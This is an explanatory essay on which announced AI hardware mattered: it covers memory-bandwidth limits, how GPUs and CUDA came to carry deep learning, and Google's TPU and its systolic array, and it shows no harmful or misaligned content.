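# Which announced AI hardware breakthroughs mattered, and how forecasters could have known

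## What does an AI chip have to do, and when has one mattered?

An AI chip runs neural networks faster or more cheaply than a general-purpose processor can. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image generators and most other current AI. The most common kind of AI chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which has many small arithmetic units and was first built for video games. The second most common is the tensor accelerator, a digital chip that mainly multiplies matrices. The best-known tensor accelerator is Google's tensor processing unit (TPU).

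GPUs and tensor accelerators now do nearly all the world's AI work. Since the 1980s, companies and laboratories have announced many other kinds of hardware as the future of computing or of AI, including designs that calculate with light, imitate nerve cells, store numbers in the electrical resistance of a tiny component, or turn a whole silicon wafer into one processor. These do little or none of the world's AI work. Whether an outsider could have foreseen this depends on the public evidence at the time of each announcement. Judging that evidence takes some knowledge of the work AI chips do and the same definition of success for every case.

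### The arithmetic

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another, layer by layer. To compute each output of a typical layer, the chip multiplies every input by a stored number, called a weight, and adds up the products. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total is called a multiply-accumulate, which engineers usually count as two operations. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so it takes two million operations for each list of inputs. When the chip processes many lists together, it multiplies two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers.

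In *AI Chip Architectures*, Peake describes the transformer, the type of network used in current chatbots, as a sequence of matrix multiplications with steps that need less computation in between. Because the order of the steps hardly varies, a designer can give most of a chip's area to arithmetic units and little to the control circuits that a general-purpose processor needs. Designers had more reason to do this as improvements in general-purpose processors slowed. Peake reports that the speed of a single stream of instructions rose 52 percent a year in the 1980s but only 3 percent a year by 2018.

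Numerical precision is the number of bits a chip uses for each number. Using fewer bits makes the numbers coarser, but they take up less memory and the circuits that multiply them are smaller. A model with 100 billion weights fills 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 100 gigabytes at 8 bits. Precision also affects a chip's peak performance, which is the most operations per second that its circuits allow. According to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, halving the number of bits usually doubles peak performance. A maker can therefore double an advertised speed by quoting it at half the precision, so two peak figures are comparable only at the same precision. Epoch AI compares chips at 8 bits, a format now widely used for running models and, at the major laboratories, for training them.

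In training, the computer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. Inference runs the finished model. For a chatbot, inference has two stages, which Move the Needle's *Why does AI need so much memory to answer a question?* (2026) explains for general readers. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the whole question and can handle many words in parallel. In the second, decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

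### The bandwidth limit

The weights of a large model do not fit in the small, fast memory inside a conventional processor, so the processor has to fetch them from separate memory chips beside it. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can move between those chips and the processor's arithmetic units. When the bytes arrive too slowly, the arithmetic units sit idle, however many there are.

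Engineers express this as a ceiling on delivered performance, the speed that a real program gets:

delivered speed ≤ the smaller of (peak speed) and (bandwidth × operations per byte)

A task's "operations per byte" is the amount of arithmetic the program does with each byte it fetches. Suppose a chip has a peak of 100 trillion operations a second and a memory bandwidth of 1 terabyte (a trillion bytes) a second. On a task with 20 operations per byte, the memory can supply enough data for 1 trillion × 20 = 20 trillion operations a second, so the chip reaches no more than a fifth of its peak. Doubling the peak speed would not raise that limit, but doubling the bandwidth would raise it to 40 trillion. The original chip could reach its peak only on tasks with 100 or more operations per byte.

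Chatbots fall well short of that when they write an answer for one person. For each token, the chip has to read essentially every weight and use it for one multiplication and one addition. An 8-bit weight occupies one byte, so the chip does 2 operations per byte. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives the bandwidth of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, as 3.35 terabytes a second. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights fills 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read all of them about 48 times a second, so one user can get at most about 48 tokens a second from it, regardless of the chip's peak speed.

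Operators get round this limit by answering many people at once, so that a single fetch of each weight serves all of them. In the worked example, the model does 20 operations per byte when it handles ten conversations together. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia's newer B200 has 8 terabytes a second of bandwidth and a peak of 9,000 trillion operations a second at 4 bits. It therefore needs about 1,125 operations per byte to reach its peak. One conversation at 4 bits supplies 4 operations per byte, which uses less than half a percent of that peak. About 280 simultaneous conversations would be enough if the weights were the only data to fetch. The real requirement is higher because each conversation also has its own working data, which the chip cannot share among users.

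Comparing Nvidia's H100 and H200 is close to a controlled experiment on this point, because the two chips have the same arithmetic circuits but the H200 has larger and faster memory. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investor's analysis, puts the H200's output at up to 1.9 times the H100's on a model with 70 billion weights. All of that gain came from memory. Bandwidth rose only 1.43 times, to 4.8 terabytes a second, so it cannot account for the whole gain. The extra capacity probably accounts for much of the rest. At 8 bits per weight, the model leaves about 10 gigabytes free in an H100 and 71 in an H200, so the H200 has room for many more conversations at a time.

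Training reuses each weight across large batches of examples, so its limit is typically peak speed rather than bandwidth, according to Epoch AI. A chip can therefore be good at training and mediocre at decode, or the reverse. The formula also leaves out some things that matter. A large model occupies many chips, and data must travel between them, which is why *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) counts the links between chips along with memory. Poor software can also keep a program far below the ceiling. A buyer therefore cannot work out what a chip will deliver from a launch announcement that gives only its peak speed.

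### Four outcomes

Technical merit is separate from commercial success, and the six hardware families below have had very different fates. Four terms describe their status as of December 2026.

Hardware is consequential if it does a measurable share of the world's AI computing. It is niche if customers pay for it and use it for AI work, but its share of AI computing is small. It is redirected if the technology came to be used for a different job from the one its makers announced. It is a dead end so far if the claim has not led to an AI product in regular use. The last label includes "so far" because a later product could change the verdict.

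Each verdict applies to a particular public claim, and the announcement date is the day a maker or laboratory first made it. Evidence from after that date can settle how the claim turned out but not what a forecaster should have believed at the time, so it should be kept separate from evidence available then.

### Who carries the world's AI computing

The best public measure of "measurable share" comes from Epoch AI, which counts chips in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's share of cumulative computing power, measured this way, fell from 100 percent in early 2022 to about 65 percent at the end of 2025, when Google's had reached about 18 percent.

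The first of those numbers, 100 percent, reflects missing data. Epoch AI's table has rows only for Nvidia before the last quarter of 2022, although Google had announced the TPU in 2016. Estimates for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024. The fall from 100 percent therefore overstates how much share Nvidia lost.

The figures for the end of 2025 are firmer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google had TPUs equivalent to almost 4 million H100s (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). Epoch AI estimates that makers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by then, which puts the TPU's share between 15 and 23 percent. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 looked similar. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Nvidia 65.5 percent of the computing power sold that quarter, and its figures imply 22 percent for Google, 5 percent each for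 AMD and Amazon, and 3 percent for Huawei.

More recent data cover only Google. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the computing power of the TPUs shipped in a quarter doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, which is also about twice the level of late 2025. The number of chips rose by only about 65 percent, to roughly 800,000, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips. Across the whole market, computing power sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held, makers sold about 9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, and Google's share was again near 22 percent. This estimate is extrapolated from a trend, but it gives no sign that the TPU's position has weakened.

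The most important limit on what these shares can prove is coverage. The estimates began with five makers, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* now lists a sixth, the Chinese firm Cambricon. They leave out smaller manufacturers such as Groq and Cerebras, and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. A chip missing from the data may therefore still provide some of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI holds that the makers it tracks account for the large majority of that computing, so all the missing chips together can account for only the remainder.

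The estimates also change. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for early 2026 records a 36 percent increase in the estimated computing power of TPUs and a cut in the estimated number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Given corrections that large, differences of a few points between makers mean little. Not all the chips sold are in use, either. Epoch AI guesses that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025.

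H100-equivalents count peak operations. Because of the bandwidth limit, they measure training capacity better than inference capacity. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. A maker whose chips have unusually fast memory could therefore have a larger share of the world's useful inference capacity than of its H100-equivalents.

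Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts which chips research papers mention, and projects that Nvidia's will get about 91 percent of mentions in 2026. That is higher than Nvidia's 65 percent share of computing power because Google keeps most of its TPUs for itself and its cloud customers, while researchers everywhere can buy a GPU. Nvidia leads by a wide margin on either measure, but Google's share depends heavily on which one is used. Computing power is the better measure here because the question is which chips do the work.

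No fixed percentage separates consequential chips from niche ones, but these cases are clear without one. The TPU has close to a fifth of the total. Cerebras, which makes the wafer-scale engine, has paying customers and, by Peake's account, runs models for OpenAI, but it falls in the small remainder outside Epoch AI's count. Peake lists GPUs, tensor accelerators, Cerebras and Groq as the designs with real deployment, and lists neuromorphic chips (those modelled on nerve cells) and photonic chips (those that compute with light) only among the designs still in development.

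| Hardware | Who announced it | Announcement date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical computer, which calculates with light | Bell Labs; later, start-up companies | 1990; second wave after 2015 | Redirected: light carries data between machines |
| GPU computing, which opened graphics chips to general programs | Nvidia | 2006 | Consequential |
| Memristor, a component that stores data as resistance | HP | 2008 | Dead end so far |
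| TrueNorth, a neuromorphic chip | IBM | 2014 | Dead end so far |
| TPU, a tensor accelerator | Google | 2016 | Consequential |
| Wafer-scale engine, a processor the size of a silicon wafer | Cerebras | 2019 | Niche |

### Six candidate signals

A signal, in what follows, is a fact that an outsider could check and that might separate consequential hardware from the rest. The comparison is always with the incumbent, the hardware that buyers already use when a rival appears. Six candidates seem worth testing against the cases:

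1. The chip runs programs that people have already written.
2. Someone has measured it on work that buyers already do.
3. Established factories can make it, or another market pays for its development.
4. A named user depends on it.
5. Its lead over the incumbent is large enough to outlast the likely delay.
6. The maker keeps to its schedule, which on the announcement date an outsider can judge only from earlier products.

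## What could be seen in GPUs before deep learning took off?

On 8 November 2006, Nvidia introduced CUDA, which opened its graphics chips (GPUs) to general programs. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was then a minor research interest, and it remained so for most of the field until a neural network won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Over those six years, the public evidence on GPUs and neural networks grew from one modest experiment to measurements that a careful reader could have acted on.

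### How a GPU does the arithmetic

A video game has to compute the colours of about a million pixels dozens of times a second. The colour of one pixel seldom depends on that of its neighbours, so graphics chips have many arithmetic units to work on different pixels at once.

The GeForce GTX 280, a games card that Nvidia launched in 2008, is a good example because machine-learning researchers soon used it. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) describes its layout. The chip has 30 multiprocessors with 8 small cores each, or 240 cores in all. A program for it runs as thousands of threads, each applying the same short set of instructions to its own piece of the data. The programmer groups the threads into blocks, and the hardware assigns each block to one multiprocessor, where its threads share 16 kilobytes of very fast memory. Every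 thread can also read the card's main memory, which holds 1 gigabyte but is about a tenth as fast.

Reading main memory takes much longer than a multiplication. The card keeps its cores busy during the delay by having far more threads ready than it has cores. While some threads wait for data, the cores run others whose data has arrived. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor in every computer, runs only a few threads and relies on large caches (stores of recently used data) to shorten their waits.

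Matrix multiplication suits this layout very well. Each number in the result is a sum of products from one row and one column, and can be computed independently of the others. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices therefore splits into a million separate sums, one for each thread. Threads in the same block also use many of the same rows and columns, so they can load these once into the fast shared memory. This raises the number of operations per byte fetched and eases the bandwidth limit.

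The slow part was the connection between the card and the rest of the computer. Raina and colleagues reported that one such multiplication took about 20 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent moving the matrices to the card and back. A program gained from the GPU only if it left its data on the card and did a lot of work there. Training a neural network meets that condition because it uses the same weights from start to finish.

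### Calculations disguised as graphics

Before CUDA, a programmer could use a GPU's arithmetic units only through graphics commands. The programmer stored the input numbers as an image, wrote the calculation as a pixel shader (a small program that computes the colour of each pixel), and told the card to draw a shape. The card then output the results as colour values.

*Brook for GPUs* (Buck, Foley and colleagues, 2004) offered a way round this. Brook added a few features for parallel work to the programming language C, and its compiler translated programs into graphics commands. The Stanford team tested it on five tasks, including multiplying a matrix by a vector, and found it up to seven times as fast as a CPU.

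A year later, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005), in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, trained a neural network on graphics cards to recognise handwritten digits. They wrote the shaders by hand, and expressing the computation as graphics operations was awkward. Each output of a layer requires adding up many products, but a shader working on one pixel could not pass a number to the next. The card instead stored the products as an image and redrew it several times, adding parts of each row together until only the sums remained. Training the two-layer network took about twenty different shaders.

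The gain was small. On the largest network, with 1,000 units in its middle layer, an Nvidia card trained 3.3 times as fast as a plain program on a 3-gigahertz Pentium 4. But Intel's library of tuned CPU routines made the Pentium 2.2 times as fast, so the GPU was only 1.5 times as fast as the tuned CPU. On a network with 200 middle units, the tuned CPU was faster. A card from ATI, Nvidia's main rival, ran seven times as fast as the plain program, but it calculated with only 24 bits, and the trained network made about twice as many errors. In 2005, these speed-ups alone gave little reason to buy a graphics card for AI.

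The paper's economic argument was more useful to a forecaster. Steinkraus and colleagues wrote, "Using dedicated hardware to do machine learning most often ends up in disaster." One of them had seen such projects fail with analog chips and other special machines. The hardware was expensive, had poor software and was obsolete within a few years. A good graphics card, by contrast, cost $200 to $500 because gamers bought so many. New models ran the old programs, and the latest upgrade had doubled the speed. Steinkraus and colleagues expected the GPU's lead over the CPU to widen with each generation. Microsoft, where two of them worked, also applied for a patent on the idea, and the application by Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005) has a priority date of December 2003.

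### What CUDA changed

Ian Buck, an author of both papers, moved to Nvidia and led the work on CUDA. With CUDA, the programmer writes a C function that describes one thread's work and states how many threads to run. Each thread uses its own number to find its data, and threads in the same block can exchange results through their shared memory. Steinkraus and colleagues had to redraw an image to compute a sum that took a few lines of ordinary code in CUDA. In Computer Weekly's *CUDA at 20* (2026), Buck credits CUDA's success to his decision to change C as little as possible.

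The GeForce 8800, the first card that could run CUDA, was on sale the day Nvidia (2006) unveiled the software. The company promised answers to complex problems "up to 100 times faster than traditional approaches", but did not name the program or the processor behind that figure. It suggested uses in product design, data analysis, technical computing and game physics. The outside firms it quoted simulated mobile-phone antennas or analysed seismic surveys for oil companies. Nobody in the announcement mentioned AI. Nvidia (2007) released a public test version on 16 February 2007, suggesting uses in seismic processing, bioscience and finance. The finished CUDA 1.0 followed around the middle of that year.

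On the announcement date, an outsider could see a real product with a large market and customers in engineering. The evidence that it was useful for AI was a 1.5-fold gain on a small network, measured on older cards. That was enough to justify watching GPUs, but hardly enough to forecast that they would run most of the world's AI.

### Measurements on neural networks

CUDA made such experiments much easier, and better evidence soon followed. In 2008, Catanzaro et al. reported in *Fast Support Vector Machine Training and Classification on Graphics Processors* that a GPU trained support vector machines, another kind of machine-learning model, 9 to 35 times as fast as a standard CPU program. The GPU ran the finished models 81 to 138 times as fast as the standard program, but only 5 to 24 times as fast as a CPU program the researchers wrote themselves, so most of the larger speedup was due to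 the standard program being slow.

Raina and colleagues, at Stanford, made the first thorough test of GPUs on large neural networks in 2009. They aimed to train a model with 100 million weights, when the largest of the four published models they listed had 3.8 million. They studied two methods that learn from unlabelled data such as photographs. The first was the deep belief network, a stack of layers trained one at a time. To train a layer, the program computes the layer's outputs from an image, reconstructs the image from those outputs, and adjusts the weights to bring the reconstruction closer to the original. Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication. The second method, sparse coding, learns a set of building blocks such as pen strokes and describes each image as a combination of a few of them.

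For the deep belief networks, the researchers compared a GTX 280 with the 3.16-gigahertz dual-core CPU in the same computer. They used both CPU cores and the fastest math library they could find, which avoids the main weakness of the 2005 comparison. The times below are for processing one million training examples through a single layer.

| Type of layer | Weights | Dual-core CPU | GPU | Speed-up |
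|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 |
| Fully connected | 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 |
| Fully connected | 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 |
| Fully connected | 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 |
| Overlapping patches | 28 million | 9 hours | 57 minutes | 9.4 |
| Overlapping patches | 54 million | 18 hours | 107 minutes | 10.1 |

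A GPU speeds up a patch layer less than a fully connected layer, in which every input affects every output. Each output of a patch layer depends on one small square of the image, so the GPU has to multiply many small matrices.

*Large-Scale Deep Unsupervised Learning Using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) has two versions of its abstract, which give different speedups. The one in the full paper gives "up to 70 times faster", which applies to the two largest fully connected layers. The one in an online archive gives 55 times. No result in the full paper matches 55, and the sparse-coding figures also differ slightly, so the archived abstract probably comes from an earlier draft. The 70-fold figure is therefore the better one to use, but only for very large, fully connected layers.

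Even there, the comparison overstates the GPU's advantage. Between the layers with 4.2 million and 37 million weights, the GPU's time per weight fell by about 15 percent, while the CPU's more than tripled. The speed-up rose from 16 to 68 times mainly because the CPU program handled large matrices poorly. If the CPU had kept its earlier pace, the GPU would have been about 19 times as fast. A four-core CPU might have halved that to about ten. Nvidia also put a GPU's advantage in multiplying large, dense matrices at about tenfold in a later article for developers. Intel raised similar objections to GPU speed-ups in 2010.

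The other main result was that a four-layer network with about 100 million weights took around a day to train instead of several weeks. The paper has no table of timings for the whole network, which includes patch layers. A tenfold speed-up would only cut three weeks to two days, so training in around a day would require larger gains in the other layers. The claim is plausible, but the measurements for single layers are firmer evidence. For sparse coding, the GPU was 5 to 15 times as fast, but the team ran a new algorithm on the GPU and an older one on the CPU, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hardware.

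A sceptical reader could therefore cut the headline figure to a tenfold gain, which was still large for a games card that anyone could add to a desktop computer. Four years earlier, Steinkraus and colleagues had measured a 1.5-fold gain over a tuned CPU. Their forecast that the lead would widen was holding up, although the networks were too different for an exact comparison.

Other laboratories soon provided independent support. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland used a GPU to train large but conventional networks on the standard test of handwritten digits, and achieved a then-record error rate of 0.35 percent. The main lesson for forecasters was that a decades-old method could set records with enough computing power.

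AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, settled the matter for most of the field in 2012 when it won the ImageNet contest, in which programs classify photographs. Its makers trained it on two GeForce GTX 580 gaming cards, according to Peddie's *Part III*, a history of AI chips. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the pictures, an error rate more than 10 percentage points lower than the runner-up's. The result is indirect evidence about hardware, because the contest measured accuracy and nobody timed the same training run on CPUs. AlexNet mattered because it gave other researchers a reason to want large neural networks, and because its makers had used hardware that those researchers could buy in a shop.

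Nvidia released cuDNN, a free library of tuned routines for neural networks, in 2014. Programmers could then use a GPU for deep learning without writing the CUDA code themselves. Deep learning was already clearly moving to GPUs by then, so cuDNN came too late to be a useful early sign, though it helps explain why Nvidia kept its lead.

### Who paid before AI did

Until then, Nvidia's revenue came mostly from games. Its *Form 10-K* (2009), the annual report to the US securities regulator, reports revenue of $3.42 billion for the year to January 2009, including $1.91 billion from the division that mainly sold GeForce cards. Tesla, the company's line of GPUs for scientific and industrial computing, brought in about $10 million, according to insideHPC's *Nvidia Flexes Tesla Muscles* (2011). That was 0.3 percent of the total, two years after the launch of CUDA.

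Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has since described CUDA as a gamble that nearly ruined the company. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, from March 2026, he recalls that putting CUDA on every GeForce chip raised costs by 50 percent when the company's gross margin was 35 percent. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, so at 35 percent a chip that sells for $100 costs $65 to make. Raising that cost by half, to $97.50, would cut the margin to 2.5 percent.

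Nothing like that appears in the accounts. Nvidia's gross margin was 42.4 percent in the year to January 2007, when CUDA came out. For the next year, the first full year with CUDA, Nvidia (2008) reported a record 45.6 percent and said that the GeForce 8 chips, the first to run CUDA, generally earned higher margins than older ones. The margin fell to 34.3 percent in the year to January 2009, close to Huang's figure, but Nvidia attributed the fall to unsold stock, price competition and a $196 million charge for defective laptop chips. Nvidia (2010) reported that the margin had recovered to 44.7 percent by the quarter to January 2010, while its chips still included CUDA.

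Huang may have meant how much more a chip cost than the same design would have without CUDA, which outsiders cannot check. Gross margin also leaves out some of CUDA's costs, such as its programmers' salaries. According to Buck's recollection in Computer Weekly, CUDA cost billions and made no money for ten years. Nvidia's research spending rose by 24 percent in the year to January 2009, to $856 million, but the annual report does not show how much of that went to CUDA. The investment was probably large, but the published accounts do not support the story that it crushed the company's profits.

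Investors had several reasons to worry about Nvidia in 2008. *Miss by chipmaker Nvidia rattles investors* (Moritz, 2008) reported that in July the company cut its quarterly sales forecast to about $912 million, 17 percent below what analysts expected, and disclosed the defective chips. *Predicting the future is tricky business*, a commentary that month by an analyst, Dow, also cited the weak economy and a price war with ATI, which had forced Nvidia to cut the price of the GTX 280 from $649 to $499. Nvidia's share price had fallen 60 percent since January. Dow counted GPU computing among the few bright spots. He also reported that Pat Gelsinger, a senior vice president at Intel, had dismissed CUDA as a future footnote in the history of computing, and that such remarks from Intel alarmed investors.

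Some analysts saw a business in GPU computing. In 2009, VizWorld reported that Patrick Newton of the investment bank Stifel Nicolaus thought Nvidia's Tesla line could bring in $100 million that fiscal year. It brought in about $25 million, but passed $100 million the next year, so his forecast was a year early. Tesla's customers were still mostly scientific and industrial. Nvidia's 2009 report lists Motorola, Chevron, GE's health-care business and General Mills.

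User figures gave an earlier sign than revenue did. Nvidia (2008) counted more than 60,000 downloads of the CUDA compiler by June 2008. In its 2009 annual report, the company claimed 25,000 developers and more than 100 universities teaching CUDA. By the end of 2010, according to insideHPC, downloads had passed 700,000, and at least 200 million cards in use could run the software. These are the company's own counts, and a download does not prove that anyone wrote a program. Still, a student who wanted to try CUDA often already had a suitable card, bought for games.

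### Parallel chips that did not become AI hardware

Other companies were building chips with many cores, and some of those chips looked at least as promising. Intel planned a graphics card called Larrabee with many x86 cores, the type found in ordinary PCs. Peddie describes how it would have drawn images in software instead of with the fixed circuits of a normal GPU. Intel was the largest chipmaker at the time, and millions of programmers already knew x86, but Intel cancelled the card before it went on sale.

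Intel brought the design back in 2012 as Xeon Phi, a processor for scientific computing with up to 61 cores. AlexNet appeared the same year, and neural-network researchers already had working CUDA programs. Intel launched a version for deep learning in 2017, and Xeon Phi left the market in 2020. Peddie blames its late timing and the work of moving programs to Intel's library, a form of software lock-in that affects most rival chips. Researchers had to do this work even though the x86 cores were familiar, because a program written for a few cores does not automatically make good use of 61.

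The Cell processor, from Sony, Toshiba and IBM, is a harder case because video game sales also funded it, yet it did not become AI hardware. It was the main processor of the PlayStation 3, which went on sale in the same month as Nvidia's announcement. Cell had one general-purpose core and eight small ones for arithmetic. Each small core could work only on data in its own 256 kilobytes of memory, and programmers had to write code to move data in and out. A version of Cell powered Roadrunner, which in 2008 became the first supercomputer to sustain a million billion calculations a second.

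Jon Peddie Research, looking back on 2010, gives price as the reason, because Cell and other parallel chips could not match Tesla in calculations per dollar. Ease of programming probably mattered too. CUDA programmers also had to think about where their data was, but the hardware switched between threads for them, and they could work on an ordinary PC with a card they might already own.

ATI is the closest comparison to Nvidia. It sold GPUs to the same gamers, often for less money, and in 2005 its card ran a trained neural network faster than Nvidia's. Neither games revenue nor raw speed can therefore explain why researchers settled on Nvidia. The most visible difference was CUDA and the number of people learning it.

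### When the evidence became strong

Strong evidence is best dated to June 2009, two years and seven months after the announcement, when Raina and colleagues presented their results at a leading machine-learning conference. An outsider could then point to at least a tenfold gain on large neural networks, a $499 card, tens of thousands of CUDA programmers, and a games market that would pay for the next generation of chips. The models they had tested soon went out of fashion, but the case for GPUs remained as strong because most of the computing time for the networks that replaced them also went to multiplying matrices.

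This evidence supported the forecast that if people came to need large neural networks, they would probably train them on GPUs. It was much less useful for predicting whether that demand would come or how large it would be. The first strong public evidence of demand was AlexNet's win in the autumn of 2012, almost six years after Nvidia's announcement.

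## Why did Google's TPU last when most other AI accelerators did not?

In 2013, the year after AlexNet's win, Google projected that its data centres would need twice as much computing power if each user spent three minutes a day on voice search using neural networks (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, 2017). Google responded by designing its own chip, the TPU.

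Other companies have also built chips to multiply matrices, some more than twenty years before Google and on the same principle, but most of those chips are gone. The fact that Google was its own customer does not fully explain why the TPU lasted. Google did not have to persuade anyone to buy its chips, but neither did Tesla, which shut down its own chip project, Dojo, in 2025.

### How a systolic array works

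The main part of the TPU is a systolic array, a grid of small arithmetic units that pass numbers to their neighbours. H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson described the idea around 1980. "Systolic" refers to the heartbeat, because numbers move through the grid in regular pulses.

The TPU's systolic array saves energy by fetching each number from memory once and using it many times. Reading a number from a large on-chip memory takes much more energy than multiplying it, so a chip that reads from memory for every multiplication uses most of its energy on those reads.

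Each cell holds one weight, which stays in place while the inputs move past it. At every tick of the chip's clock, a cell takes an input from its left-hand neighbour and a partial sum from the neighbour above. It multiplies the input by its weight, adds the product to the partial sum, and passes the input right and the new sum down. The sums that leave the bottom row are the layer's outputs.

For example, suppose a two-by-two grid of cells holds the weights 1 and 2 in its top row and 3 and 4 in its bottom row. For the inputs 5 and 6, the outputs should be 5×1 + 6×3 = 23 and 5×2 + 6×4 = 34. The 5 enters the top row, and the 6 enters the bottom row one tick later so that it arrives with the partial sum from above. A second pair of inputs, 7 and 8, follows one tick behind the first.

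| Tick | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5×1 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 7×1 = 7 | 5×2 = 10 | 5 + 6×3 = **23** | idle |
| 3 | idle | 7×2 = 14 | 7 + 8×3 = **31** | 10 + 6×4 = **34** |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 14 + 8×4 = **46** |

The bold numbers are the finished outputs, 23 and 34 for the first pair and 31 and 46 for the second. Half the slots in the table are idle because the grid takes time to fill and empty. With 200 pairs one after another, the cells would be busy 99 percent of the time.

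The first TPU had a 256-by-256 grid of 65,536 cells, so it used each input 256 times after reading it once. Each cell did two operations per clock cycle, and at 700 million cycles a second the chip's peak was 92 trillion operations a second. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) estimated in the slides for a conference talk, *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, that the grid cut the energy overhead of each calculation more than tenfold. Control circuits took up only 2 percent of the chip.

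A larger grid is not always faster. One of Google's programs used 600 by 600 matrices, which the TPU split into nine tiles, taking 18 microseconds in total. A 512 by 512 grid would need only four tiles, but each would take four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds. Much of the larger grid would hold no useful weights.

### A chip for work that Google already had

Google had considered special chips as early as 2006 but decided against them. Jouppi and colleagues explain that few of its programs could have used one, and those could run on spare processors in its data centres at almost no cost. Google reconsidered after the voice-search projection indicated that there would no longer be enough spare processors.

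The engineers first tried field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits a customer can reconfigure after purchase. They dropped them because those then on sale were slower than GPUs. Google bought GPUs for training and set out to build a chip only for inference that would deliver ten times the GPU's performance for the same cost.

The TPU was running in Google's data centres 15 months after the project began. The schedule forced some compromises. The team put the chip on a card that fitted into existing servers, as a GPU does, and had the server send it instructions one by one instead of having the chip fetch its own. They left out most energy-saving features, so a TPU running one image program at a tenth of its maximum load still drew 88 percent of its full power. They also used ordinary, fairly slow memory, which turned out to be the chip's main weakness.

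Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the TPU on 18 May 2016, claiming ten times the performance per watt of other hardware. In a blog post the same day, Norman Jouppi, the chip's senior architect, wrote that TPUs had been running in Google's data centres for more than a year. They helped to rank search results and had run AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol that March. Outsiders could not check the tenfold claim at the time, since Google had named neither the rival hardware nor the test. But the chip already had a very large user, which is rare for a processor this new.

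### What Google measured

A year later, in the 2017 paper, Google's engineers reported measurements comparing the TPU with two chips from the same data centres, Nvidia's K80 GPU and an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU. They used six programs from Google's own services that represented 95 percent of its inference work. Two were fully connected networks (61 percent of inference work). The others were two recurrent networks (29 percent), which process a sequence such as a sentence step by step, and two convolutional networks (5 percent), which apply the same weights to each patch of an image.

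| Program | Weights | Multiply-accumulates per byte of weights | Delivered speed, trillion operations a second | Speed relative to the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected A | 20 million | 200 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| Fully connected B | 5 million | 168 | 9.7 | 60.0 |
| Recurrent A | 52 million | 64 | 3.7 | 8.0 |
| Recurrent B | 34 million | 96 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Convolutional A | 8 million | 2,888 | 86.0 | 25.4 |
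| Convolutional B | 100 million | 1,750 | 14.1 | 26.3 |

The paper's headline result is that the TPU was 15 times as fast as the GPU and 30 times as fast as the CPU, with each program weighted by how much Google used it. With all programs weighted equally, the TPU was 13 times as fast as the GPU and 14.5 times as fast as the CPU. Results varied widely by program, and on one of the recurrent networks the TPU was no faster than the GPU.

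Memory bandwidth explains most of the weak results. The TPU could fetch only 34 gigabytes of weights a second, so it needed about 1,350 multiply-accumulates per byte to reach its peak. The first fully connected program did 200 per byte. Each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so the program was limited to 34 billion × 200 × 2 = 13.6 trillion operations a second. The chip delivered 12.3 trillion, which was 13 percent of its peak but still almost 17 times as fast as the GPU. Memory bandwidth also limited the other fully connected network and both recurrent ones, for a total of four of the six programs.

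Deadlines also helped the TPU. Many of these programs answered users directly, and the developers of one required 99 percent of its answers within 7 milliseconds. GPUs work best on large batches, but collecting a large batch keeps the first user waiting. Under the deadline, the GPU produced about 13,500 answers a second, 37 percent of its maximum, while the TPU produced 225,000, or 80 percent of its maximum. Without the deadline, the TPU's lead would have been less than eightfold instead of about seventeenfold.

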